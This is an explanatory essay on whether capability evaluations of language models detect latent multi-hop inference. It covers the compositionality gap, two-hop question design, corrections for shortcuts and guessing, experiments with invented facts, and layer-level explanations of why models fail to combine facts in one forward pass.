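# Do capability evaluations of language models detect what the models can infer from what they know?

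## What does it mean to say that a model can infer something?

A capability evaluation is a test meant to show what an AI system can do, rather than what it tends to do. Companies that build large language models (programs that produce text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing) run such tests before releasing a model, and academic groups and government institutes run their own. Many of the tests check whether a model knows a fact or can finish a task. It is harder to check whether a model can work out what follows from the facts it has, partly because people mean several different things by "can work out".

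Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, starts by asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. Swift was born in 1989, and Camilo José Cela won the prize that year. This is a two-hop question because answering it takes two steps of inference, or hops, each using one fact. The intermediate answer that links the hops, 1989, is called the bridge entity, and the question never mentions it. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) gives the general pattern, in which a model knows that the father of A is B and that the teacher of B is C, and the evaluator asks who the teacher of the father of A is.

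A model can arrive at Cela by first writing "Swift was born in 1989, the 1989 laureate was Cela". Reasoning that a model writes out before it answers is called a chain of thought. If the model instead answers "Camilo José Cela" at once, any combining of the two facts happened inside the model, which is called latent reasoning. Evans uses a wider term, out-of-context reasoning, for every case where a model reaches a conclusion through reasoning that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. This includes conclusions that a model forms during training from facts scattered over many documents. He concedes that researchers often cannot be sure a model reasoned at all, since it may have memorised the answer. He thinks memorisation is unlikely for the Swift question. That seems right, but it is a judgement about what people write on the internet, not a measurement.

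### Four things behind one score

Suppose a model gets 50% on a set of questions that call for inference. A reader of that figure could take it to be about any of these:

- The model knows each premise: asked separately, it gives 1989 and it gives Cela.
- It draws the conclusion when someone asks for it.
- It draws the conclusion unasked, in the course of doing something else.
- It states the conclusion in the answer that the user or the evaluator reads.

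Each of these can be true without the next. For example, a model may give both facts correctly when asked for them one at a time but name the wrong laureate when it has to combine them. The compositionality gap is the share of such failures among questions whose component facts the model knows.

Now suppose a user asks the model to proofread an essay on Swift, and the essay claims that Octavio Paz won the literature prize in the year of her birth. (Paz won in 1990.) A model that answers the direct question correctly may fix the commas but leave this error, because nothing in the task raised the matter. There is decent evidence that this happens, although the experiments use other material. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses two-sentence stories. In one, a can of crisps contains mould and Mary carries it to the supermarket checkout. When asked whether Mary knows about the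 mould, recent models nearly always answer correctly that she doesn't. When the question was instead whether she would pay for the can or report it, accuracy fell by at least 30% for several large models, including GPT-5. The evaluator asks a question in both cases, but to answer the second, the model has to infer what Mary knows without being prompted to.

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) reran these stories on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Its overall score of 51.5% averages three very different scores: 99.4% on what the character knows, 28.9% on what she will do and 26.2% on whether her behaviour was reasonable. The questions have two options, so 28.9% is well below the 50% expected from guessing. The model systematically predicts what Mary would do if she knew. When the prompt reminded the model of her mental state,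 the 28.9% rose to 63.2%, so much of the failure came from not using an inference the model could make. The rest may be a real inability to infer behaviour from belief, and Saxena and colleagues leave that open.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the proofreading case. It tested models on an image and an instruction with a hidden flaw, such as an order to put away "the computer" when several stand on the desk. OpenAI's o3 pointed out the flaw in 31% of cases. When asked directly whether there was such a flaw, it answered correctly in 83%. The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because random guessing would get the direct yes/no question right about half the time, and because that question named the kind of flaw to look for.

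These models are no longer the strongest. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested 25 newer ones on bundles of invented letters and receipts, each of which hides a logic puzzle. When the prompt did not state the puzzle's question, GPT-6 Astra solved 80% and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 22%, although the two did about equally well at recovering the facts of the hidden story. A solution required every fact and the final action to be correct, so Opus 5.5 seems to have drawn most of the conclusions but not followed them through to the right action. GPT-6 Sol did better without the question than with it. The study is a single-author preprint with one configuration per model, and its prompt still said that there was something to figure out, which a user who wants an essay proofread would not do. Still, the results suggest that the gap between asked and unasked inference has become very uneven across newer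 models rather than closing.

A model may also draw a conclusion without stating it in its answer. The proofreading model might note in its chain of thought that the 1989 laureate was Cela, then leave Paz in the essay because the user only wanted the commas fixed. Yan and colleagues measured something like this by scoring the reasoning and the final answer separately. GPT-4o identified the hidden flaw in its written reasoning in 40.9% of cases and in its answer in 17.7%. The smaller open models in the study showed almost no such gap; if they missed the flaw in the answer, they had generally missed it in the reasoning too. This method detects an unstated conclusion only if the model writes it in its reasoning. Someone reading the outputs could not tell whether a model had drawn a conclusion silently and left it out or had never drawn it.

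### Why knowing the premises is not enough

A reasoner can know that Swift was born in 1989 and know who won in 1989, yet not know who won in the year Swift was born. People are often in this position. Someone may know that her sister's birthday is on 3 June and that a meeting is on 3 June, and still accept the meeting. Anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic has the premises of many theorems that nobody has proved. Philosophers call a reasoner who knows everything that follows from what it knows "logically omniscient", and they treat this as an idealisation. An actual reasoner needs something to prompt the question, has to bring both facts to mind at the same time, and has to get from one to the other, which takes work and can go wrong.

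Language models have a similar problem. A model learns facts from text and retrieves them in response to text. Sentences about Taylor Swift make "1989" a likely continuation, and sentences about the 1989 Nobel Prize make "Cela" likely. The two-hop question contains "Taylor Swift" and "Nobel Prize" but not "1989", the cue needed to retrieve the laureate. If the model writes out its steps, "1989" appears in the text and can serve as that cue. If it answers at once, it has to produce the year internally and use it to look up the laureate before writing the first word of the answer. Having learned the two facts separately doesn't ensure that it can do this.

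### What the model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer the most careful answer so far to which of the four things is the capability, adapted from philosophical work on human abilities. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. More exactly, a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, reliably across test questions, the model succeeds at X if the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at doing X. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for picking each next word. They compare the model to a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He keeps that ability when someone dims the lights, so failing a test in a dark room would not show that he lacks it.

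Harding and Sharadin replace talk of a model "trying", which invites suspicion, with a behavioural test. An output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when the question changes in ways that matter for X, and otherwise stays the same. Suppose the question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. Replacing Swift with Adele, born in 1988, should change the answer from Cela to Naguib Mahfouz, while rewording the question without changing its meaning should leave the answer the same. A model that had merely learned to say "Cela" whenever Swift and the Nobel Prize appear together would fail the test when Adele replaced Swift. Harding and Sharadin add that no behavioural test can settle every case, and that researchers may have to look inside the model.

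Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, show why the first half of this test is worth applying. They started with a question from social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models answered "walk", failing to account for the fact that the car has to be there. But a model could also answer "drive" without inferring this, if it just favours the cautious option. So they wrote 100 scenarios in pairs, with a hidden constraint in one version and a one-fact edit that removes it in the other (for example, a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry). Their measure, selectivity, is the rate at which a model picks the constrained action when the constraint applies, minus the rate at which it picks that action when the constraint does not apply. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the constrained action every time the constraint applied, but also in 18%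 of trials where it did not, for a selectivity of about 0.82. Human raters had a selectivity of 0.87. GPT-5.4 was right 92% of the time when the constraint applied, but its selectivity was 0.61. An evaluator who tested only the constrained versions would have credited both models with more inference than they showed.

Because the definition requires success only under "some set of background conditions", succeeding in one setup is enough to show that a model has a capability, while a failure shows only that this particular setup did not bring it out. Evaluators therefore look for better setups. Elicitation is the attempt to get a model's best performance, using methods such as prompts, written reasoning, tools, larger token budgets and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it plan, call tools and act over many turns. A token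 budget is the limit on how much text a model may process and produce in one attempt, counted in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words.

Harding and Sharadin would not treat all of these alike. They think a chain of thought raises the odds of success once the model is trying. Fine-tuning, strictly speaking, produces a different model, but if a small amount is enough, that is indirect evidence that the original already had the capability. They are inclined to say that a very elaborate scaffold also produces a new system. Their definition implies that a model that gets to Cela only by writing out the steps can make the inference. Whether it can do so latently is a narrower question, which has to be tested without written steps.

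Harding and Sharadin raise a difficulty with their own account. Suppose developers train a model so thoroughly against hate speech that it never attempts any, under any prompt. It might still be true that if the model tried, it would succeed. If so, the model has the ability under their definition, although intuitively the training removed it. They suggest a repair from the literature on human agents, which requires that some action be practically available to the model such that, if it tried that action, it would do X. An action's availability is roughly its probability. This handles the extreme case, but probability comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how improbable an attempt may be before the model no longer has the capability. Their evaluation procedure discards every output that was not an attempt, so for this model it would discard every output.

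The proofreading model is a less extreme version of the imaginary case. It draws the conclusion whenever someone asks and hardly ever otherwise. On Harding and Sharadin's account, it has the capability, and how often it uses that capability unasked reflects its propensity to try, which they recommend reporting separately where it matters. This distinction seems right, but it means that a user can learn little from an entirely correct capability evaluation about what the model will detect in her essay.

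### A score is already an inference

Evaluators have to estimate a capability in this sense from a model's answers, because they never observe it directly. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper in the proceedings of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, that anyone who reads a benchmark score as evidence of capability has already assumed a theory of what capability is, usually without saying which. The common practice of averaging over questions matches classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error, and the errors are assumed to average out to zero and be unrelated to ability. That assumption is tolerable for people sitting an exam but doubtful for language models, because rewording a question or changing the surrounding text can shift a model's answers consistently in one direction, and averaging over more questions in the same style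 will not remove that shift.

One of the alternatives they borrow from educational testing fits two-hop questions well. It treats each question as requiring certain skills. If the test-taker has all of them, she still gets the question wrong with some probability *s*, a slip. If she lacks one, she still gets it right with some probability *g*, a guess, which includes getting there by a shortcut, a route to the right answer that skips the inference under test. Say a model has all the required skills for a share *m* of the questions. Then, if *s* and *g* are the same for every question, its expected score is

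*m*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *m*)*g*.

The score alone does not determine *m*. To use made-up rates, if a model scores 60% with 10% slips and 25% lucky answers (as with four options), *m* is about 54%. With 30% slips and 5% lucky answers, the same score gives an *m* of about 85%.

Slips can lead an evaluation to a false negative, a verdict that the model lacks a capability it has, and guesses can lead to a false positive, a verdict that it has a capability it lacks. Slips need not involve reasoning. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and errors in the program that reads off the answer as reasons not to conclude from a single failed item that the model lacks a capability.

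The choice of which skills to list also matters. When Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, their estimates of the models' social reasoning rose markedly once they added "world knowledge" as a separate skill, because poor results on tasks such as film recommendation no longer had to count against social reasoning. The models' answers were the same in both analyses. An evaluator who lists only "knows birth years" and "knows laureates" as the skills behind the Swift question likewise has to attribute every wrong answer to ignorance or a slip, because the list leaves out the skill of combining the two.

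How much this matters in practice is debatable. In the same experiment, plain averages and a more elaborate model that weighs questions by difficulty ranked the systems in mostly the same order. Jo and Wilson also discuss the view that benchmarks are engineering tools, useful if they are quick and roughly track progress, whatever they measure. They reply that making the assumptions explicit need not slow anyone down, and that people reuse the scores for larger claims. The engineering view is reasonable for a developer comparing two drafts of the same model. It does not help someone who wants to say that a model cannot combine two facts, because that is a claim about *m*, and inferring *m* from the score requires values for *s* and *g* that the score does not provide.

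## How can a test tell inference from memory?

An evaluator cannot calculate *s* and *g* from a score, but she can design a test that keeps lucky answers rare and lets her estimate how many remain. Most researchers use roughly the same design for questions that combine two facts. They pick two facts that share a bridge entity, ask about each fact alone, ask the combined question with or without written steps, and compare the result with what guessing would produce.

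### Building a two-hop test

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests two-hop inference with 20 chains, each running from a subject through a bridge to an answer, such as Mona Lisa → Leonardo → Italy. Each chain has a question about the first hop, a question about the second, and three wordings of the combined question. Three small open models answered 19 or 20 of the 20 questions correctly on each hop, but only 11 or 12 on the first wording of the combined question. Their typical mistake was to answer with the bridge, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, which suggests that they made the first hop but not the second.

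Twenty chains are enough for little more than an illustration. Rewording the combined question raised one model's score from 12 to 14, or ten percentage points. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) used 1,500 questions, drawn from a pool of about 71,500 on real people, works and places. It reports each model's results only on the questions where the model had answered both single-hop questions correctly. Without that filter, a wrong answer could mean either that the model failed to combine the facts or that it didn't know one of them.

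The facts in such a test need to be chosen carefully. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) built questions with unrelated steps, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year you get by adding the atomic number of technetium to 1900. He left out years in which several people shared a prize, because those questions have no single right answer. He also avoided phrases like "the 17th US president", which writers use so often for Andrew Johnson that a model may treat it as another name for him. A question about the 17th president's birthday would then be closer to one hop than two.

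A model can also fail a combined question because of how it is asked. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025), the model sees ten example pairs, for instance ten book titles each followed by the author's year of birth, and then a new title. The prompt does not explain how the titles and years are related, so a model could know the author and the year and still fail because it did not spot the pattern. That would be a slip in the previous section's sense. A full question, such as the one about Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize, avoids this problem because it states the relation.

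Next, the evaluator decides whether the model may write out its steps. To test latent reasoning, she has to keep the bridge out of the output, and telling the model to answer directly may not be enough. Balesni and colleagues rejected any answer from their fine-tuned models that mentioned the bridge, even if the final answer was right. In their tests on real facts, they left out OpenAI's o-series models, which reason before answering, because evaluators cannot always suppress that reasoning. Greenblatt had the same problem with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so he wrote the beginning of its reply himself, counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong, and capped the output at 20 tokens. He still estimates a bit under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated its score.

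Allowing written steps on the same questions is a good way to check the questions. Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of Greenblatt's questions right when it could reason first, and 99.7% of the single hops. Bad questions or missing facts can therefore explain only a few of its failures without written steps.

### What would guessing score?

A multiple-choice test can help tell inference from memory if we compare the model's score with chance and then change the values in the questions. *oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019), an early set of reasoning tests, asked questions such as when a certain musician's band first formed, with three years to choose from. A model that picks at random gets a third of these right. In a two-option test on comparing ages, one version of BERT, an early language model from Google, scored 50%, the chance rate, while a version of its successor RoBERTa scored 98%.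 But RoBERTa failed badly when the ages fell outside the range from 15 to 105. A model that had learned to compare numbers would do equally well whether a person was 90 or 190. Talmor and colleagues therefore learned more about what the model had learned from changing the ages than from the 98% score.

Open-ended questions have no fixed chance level, so evaluators have to create one. Greenblatt chose question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score under 5%. Balesni and colleagues also asked incomplete versions of their questions, leaving out either the subject or the relation that leads to the bridge. In the running example, one incomplete version would ask who won the literature prize in the year someone was born, without naming Swift. If the model still answered "Cela", its answer to the full question would be no evidence that it knows how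 to get from Swift to Cela. Balesni and colleagues discarded such cases.

They had another baseline for models whose internal probabilities they could read. They compared how well the model predicted the right answers with how well it predicted those answers shuffled at random among the questions. This can detect partial success that accuracy misses, since a model might make the right answer more likely without making it the most likely one.

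### The compositionality gap

Press, Zhang and colleagues introduced the standard measure in 2022, in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. As a formula, it is:

compositionality gap = (both facts right, combined answer wrong) ÷ (both facts right)

"Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models" tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. Larger models were better at both single-fact questions and questions that combine two facts, but they improved faster on the single-fact ones. The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those for which it gives both facts correctly, and it did not shrink as the models got larger. A model's total score can rise even when this gap stays constant. Suppose a small model gives both facts correctly for 500 questions and combines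 them correctly in 300, while a larger one gives both for 800 and combines them in 480. The larger model answers 180 more combined questions correctly, but both models fail on 40% of the questions for which they have the facts.

Newer results suggest that scale helps somewhat. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap fell from 72% to 39% between the smallest and largest Llama 3 models, and from 74% to 49% in the OLMo 2 family, on four tasks with 100 examples each. Each increase in size helped less, and they found no improvement between the Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites Press and colleagues for the claim that greater size alone does not solve the problem. Both sets of results support that claim, but the stronger claim that size makes no difference seems to hold only for GPT-3.

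Papers use different denominators to calculate the gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick define it as the proportion of examples in which the model gets both hops right and the composition wrong. Read literally, that means a proportion of all the examples, including those where the model did not know the facts. However, the percentages they report are proportions of the examples in which the model solved every hop, which is also how Press and colleagues calculate the gap. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of mathematics problems, the "composition gap" of 33–48% is instead a share of all the problem families in the test.

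Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 two-hop questions. It knows both facts needed for 600 of them and answers 360 of those correctly. It lacks at least one of the facts for each of the other 400, but still gets 40 of them right.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | (360 + 40) ÷ 1,000 | 40% |
| Compositionality gap | 240 ÷ 600 | 40% |
| The same failures as a share of all questions | 240 ÷ 1,000 | 24% |

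The two 40% figures match by coincidence. The difference between 40% and 24% is more important, because counting failures as a share of all questions can make a model look better when it knows less. A weaker model might know both facts for only 300 questions and fail to combine them in 180. Its failures would be 18% of all questions, which looks better than 24%, but its compositionality gap would be 60%.

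Press and colleagues' denominator can distort comparisons between models, because it includes only the questions whose facts a model knows, so each model gets a different set. A weak model probably knows mostly famous facts, so a difference between two models' gaps may partly reflect a difference in their questions. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing models only on questions whose facts they all know, though this leaves fewer questions.

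### Correcting for lucky answers

In the invented example, the model did not have the facts it needed for the other 400 questions but still got 40 of them right, a shortcut rate of 10%. Unless it knew the facts and missed the single-fact questions by mistake, it reached those 40 answers by some means other than the inference under test.

Suppose the same rate applies to the 600 questions whose facts the model knows. Let *x* be the number of questions on which it really combines the facts. On the remaining 600 − *x*, it gets a tenth right anyway, so

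*x* + 0.1(600 − *x*) = 360.

Solving this gives *x* ≈ 333, or about 56% of the 600, compared with the 60% that the model appeared to combine. The corrected gap is about 44%. This is the previous section's formula with *g* = 0.1 and *s* = 0, so it also assumes that a model that combines the facts always answers correctly.

The assumption that the 10% carries over is doubtful. A model tends to know facts about subjects that many people write about, and some text is also likely to mention such a subject together with the final answer. The shortcut rate could therefore easily be higher among the 600 than among the 400. At 30%, the model would combine the facts in about 43% of cases. At 60%, shortcuts would account for all 360 correct answers, and the evaluator would have no evidence of inference. She can't determine the rate from the four counts, so she has to control shortcuts through her choice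 of questions.

Grading errors can have the opposite effect and make the gap look too large. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* used GPT-5.5 to review the cases that counted as failures to combine. For each model, GPT-5.5 classified 22–29% of them as mistakes in grading or format, such as a correct answer that the grading program could not read. Removing these lowered the share of problem families counted as failures to combine from 33–48% to 24–37%. If a quarter of the 240 failures in the invented example were grading errors, the gap would drop from 40% to 30%, which is more than the 10% shortcut correction raised it.

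Some of the remaining failures were clearly real. On one family of problems, Qwen3-8B solved each intermediate step on its own in all eight attempts. When the evaluators gave it both intermediate answers, it still failed the whole problem all eight times, while another model given the same materials solved it in six of eight attempts.

### Shortcuts and how to exclude them

A test might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, and the Games that year were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. But Johansson is an American actress, and many documents mention both her and the United States. A model could answer from that association without working out the year. It could also ignore Johansson and guess the United States because it has hosted more Summer Games than any other country. Harding and Sharadin's check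 of changing a relevant detail would expose either shortcut, because the answer for Emma Stone, an American actress born in 1988, is South Korea.

Many tests contain questions that a model can answer through a shortcut, without making the inference being tested. One of the 20 chains in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* is Eiffel Tower → France → Paris, but a model can answer "Paris" without using any fact about France, because the tower is in Paris. Khandelwal and Pavlick list a chain from the Toyota Alphard, a car, to the company Toyota and then to its headquarters, which are in a city also named Toyota. A model could answer correctly by copying a word from the question. These are single examples from larger sets and do not show that the sets are worthless.

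Yang, Kassner and colleagues tried to remove such cases systematically in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, the source of the Johansson question. They excluded every question whose subject and final answer might have appeared together in training. They also chose the types of facts carefully and removed cases where a model could guess the answer or exploit a partial match between the question's wording and the answer. Their measure, latent composability, is the share of combined questions that a model answers correctly without written steps, among those whose single facts it knows. It is the complement of the compositionality gap, measured on questions chosen to rule out shortcuts.

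The results depended heavily on the kind of bridge, with the best models reaching a latent composability of 80% when the bridge was a country but only 5% when it was a year. The models did much better with written reasoning, so the low score for years does not mean that they could not follow the questions. The Taylor Swift question has a year as its bridge, the type on which these models, from around 2024, were weakest.

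An overall average for "two-hop reasoning" is hard to interpret when a model scores 80% on country questions and 5% on year questions. That model would score about 42% on a test with equal numbers of each, and far more on a test with mostly country questions. An evaluator who reports only the total is reporting a number that depends partly on the mix of questions.

Excluding pairs that may have appeared together has limits. Balesni and colleagues point out that filtering documents on the scale of a training corpus is notoriously hard, and they think this prevents strong conclusions about how much memorisation explains. Developers of leading models also rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to search other text and hope it resembles that data. A search for two names in one document will miss a page that gives the singer only a nickname. Excluding pairs also leaves only questions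 about unusual pairings, so a high score is good evidence of inference, but a low score may partly reflect how obscure the facts are.

A correct answer to a shortcut-free question may not show how the model reached it. Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the intermediate states of a small Llama 3 model to see whether the bridge appeared. When the model had to find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish, the English opposite showed up clearly before the Spanish word. When it had to go from a film to its director's year of birth, it often reached the right year with no detectable trace of the director. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether the bridge appeared. Yang and colleagues found a closer connection, with the bridge appearing more often on the kinds of question that models answered well. A model may still use the bridge when no trace is found, because these methods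 decode only some of what it represents. But the missing traces are a reason to describe such results only as correct answers without a known shortcut, unless evidence from inside the model shows two separate steps.

### Invented facts

Researchers can avoid the search through training data by making up the facts. Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains of the form "Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing", and taught them to models by fine-tuning. No document from the models' original training could have linked Russ to Showing. They also put the two facts of each chain in separate training documents, because a model that saw both in one document could have learned to associate Russ with Showing directly and answered without combining the facts. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included a question that required both facts, along with its answer, so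 that the models could learn the task. The researchers kept the questions about the other 243 chains for the test.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) makes lucky answers even rarer by using 100,000 individuals, any of whom can be the bridge. For one held-out group, a model could name X's friend and give that friend's birthday when asked for each separately, but failed when asked "What is the birthday of X's friend?"

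This control makes the test less realistic. Real facts appear many times in a model's original training, in many contexts and alongside many related facts, whereas invented ones appear during a short fine-tuning run, in sentences built from templates. Balesni and colleagues wrote 30 paraphrases of each question and answer to reduce this difference. They also argue that the models had learned the content and not just the sentences, because the models could combine the invented facts when allowed to write out the steps. A remaining difference is that each invented bridge appears in exactly two facts and one combined question. Earlier research suggests that the ratio of single to combined facts affects whether a model learns to reason or to memorise.

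The doubt was justified, because in the same study models could not combine two invented facts without written steps but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. A test that used only invented facts would have wrongly suggested that these models could not do latent two-hop reasoning. The previous section's caution about reading too much into a failure therefore applies especially to invented facts. A success is stronger evidence than a failure, but only if the evaluator has ruled out shortcuts, which is hardest to do with real facts.

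Greenblatt's questions are meant to have the benefits of both. The facts are real and the model learned them in the ordinary way, but hardly anyone has had reason to write about them in combination. One example is who won the chemistry Nobel in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The resulting set of questions is narrow and rather odd, and Greenblatt concedes that its diversity is limited. Gemini 3 Pro, answering immediately, got 46% of the two-hop questions right. This score is not directly comparable with Yang and colleagues' 5%, because many of Greenblatt's questions use a year as the bridge but require the model to work it out from another number instead of recalling it as a date.

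## Can models combine facts without writing out the steps?

Gemini 3 Pro's result of 46% suggests that some models can complete two hops before writing anything. Other careful tests have found almost no ability to do this. The way a model produces an answer is part of the explanation.

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a neural network built as a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers. The model turns each token of the question into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn revises these vectors. A layer can copy information from one token's vector to another's, and it can add facts that the model learned in training. After the last layer, the model picks the next token of its answer. Researchers call one trip through the stack a forward pass.

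### How two hops could fit into one pass

Suppose a model is asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. Its lower layers could turn "the year Taylor Swift was born" into a vector that represents 1989. Its higher layers could then combine this vector with "Nobel Prize in Literature" and retrieve the winner, Camilo José Cela.

This works only if the second fact is stored in a later layer than the one where the model recalls 1989. Suppose the model recalls Swift's birth year in layer 20 but stores the 1989 laureate in layer 10. By the time it has the year, the computation has already passed the layer that could have used it. Writing the year down solves the problem because "1989" is then part of the text, and the next forward pass can use it from the first layer.

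*Hopping Too Late* (2024) tested this explanation by running a two-hop question through a model, copying one token's vector from a late layer, and running the question again with that vector inserted into an earlier layer. The layers in between could then use what the late layer had computed. This produced the right answer to 32% to 66% of the questions the models had got wrong, depending on the model and the token. In those cases the model probably had both facts but finished the first lookup too late. The figures may somewhat overstate the support for this explanation, because they seem to count a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and there are many pairs to try.

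A few months earlier, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) had looked for each hop separately in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* They gave three Llama 2 models 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. To detect the first hop, they checked whether the model's vectors pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder when the prompt named "Superstition" than when it named another song, such as "Thriller". In the best layer, they did for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

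For the second hop, they nudged a vector so that it pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder, then checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The answer moved closer for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, where chance would again give 50%. Both hops worked in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

The evidence for the second hop was therefore weaker, and it did not grow with model size. That would help explain why the compositionality gap stayed constant in the GPT-3 family while single-fact recall improved. The averages also hide a lot of variation between question types. In the largest model, both hops worked for more than 64% of prompts in up to 12 of the 52 types. These percentages do not measure accuracy, because a shift of any size in the right direction counted as a success, even if the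 model still gave the wrong answer. The method also follows only one route through the model, so Yang and colleagues suggest it may miss some latent reasoning.

### Two invented facts, or one

Looking inside a model that answers questions about Stevie Wonder does not show whether it has simply memorised who his mother is. Balesni and colleagues ruled out that possibility by using invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing.

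They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The training data included answers to combined questions both with and without written steps, and every test prompt began with 20 worked examples. The models had therefore seen many combined questions in the right format, so a failure was very unlikely to come from misunderstanding the task.

All four models learned the single facts and did well on the new combined questions when they could write out the steps, but their accuracy was at chance when they had to answer immediately. For the two open models, the comparison with shuffled answers also showed no partial success.

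The order in which the layers store the facts does not seem to explain this. If training scattered facts evenly across the layers, the first fact would lie below the second in about half of all chains. A model held back only by the order should then get about half of the questions right, and more if it stores some facts in several places. The researchers also forced the right order in Llama by training the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into the layers above them. Performance without written steps stayed close to chance, although this staged training also damaged recall of the single facts, so the test does not fully isolate the effect of order. They also rewarded the model during training for representing the bridge in a middle layer. It learned to do this for the chains in the training data, but not for new ones.

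Llama did answer some of the combined questions without written steps when both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document. It also answered some when the prompt contained the facts, mixed in with those of ten other chains. The same-document result is weak evidence of inference, because a shared document allows the direct association that separate documents are meant to prevent. When Balesni and colleagues put facts from ten other chains between the two facts in the document, accuracy fell back to chance.

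The strongest evidence for latent reasoning came from mixing invented facts with real ones. Researchers taught Llama 3 8B 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, for example that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language, which also requires the real fact that Martin Odersky created Scala. Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without written steps, it answered roughly 20% of the combined questions correctly, well above chance. Because it was unlikely to answer correctly when it didn't know the real fact, this suggests it succeeded on perhaps 30% of the questions for which it knew both facts.

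Balesni and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say that shortcuts cannot produce this result. One of their examples seems to give Finland as Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth, and a model could guess that because Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. But a surname doesn't reveal whether someone likes Scala, and such guesses seem unlikely to account for the whole 20%.

When both facts were invented, the models scored at chance without written steps, even though their written reasoning showed that they knew the facts and understood the question. Meeting those two conditions is therefore not always enough for a model to combine facts in a single pass. Success with one real fact shows that a transformer of this size can do two hops in a single pass, and that it can use a fine-tuned fact in doing so. In all 17 sets, though, the invented fact was the first hop, so the difficulty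 may be specific to invented facts in the second hop.

### Practice with the second hop

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that may explain why the second position would matter. They trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on artificial facts. The model saw every fact on its own but only some of them combined in two-hop questions. It learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already served as a second hop in training, even when the first fact had only appeared alone. If the second fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

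When a model learns that Hay was born in Showing, its lower layers retrieve "Showing" from the name "Hay" in the text, and its upper layers only have to pass this on to the output. For the question about Russ's spouse, the lower layers produce Hay, and the upper layers have to look up Hay's birthplace, which they were not trained to do. Zhang and colleagues found evidence for this explanation inside their model. When it recalled a single fact, the upper layers did little more than convert a finished answer into output. Training the upper layers to look up the missing facts from internal vectors substantially improved accuracy on the questions the model had been failing.

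This fits the results with Scala and Showing. Ordinary text probably gives a model a lot of practice at working out which programming language someone means and then recalling something about it. The fine-tuning data gave the models no such practice with Hay. Balesni and colleagues suggest a related cause, that a vector that works for producing "Hay" as an answer may not work for looking up facts about Hay. They don't explain why the problem doesn't arise when the second fact is real.

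*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, the study with 100,000 invented individuals, tested the effect of practice on a much larger scale. The researchers pretrained small models from scratch, meaning that they trained them on a large body of text before any fine-tuning. The text included biographies that gave each person's birthday, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work, along with one friend and one enemy. For some of the people, the exposed group, it also included statements that combined two facts, such as a detail about X's friend, while for the others, the held-out group, it gave only the single facts. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the exposed group and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the held-out group.

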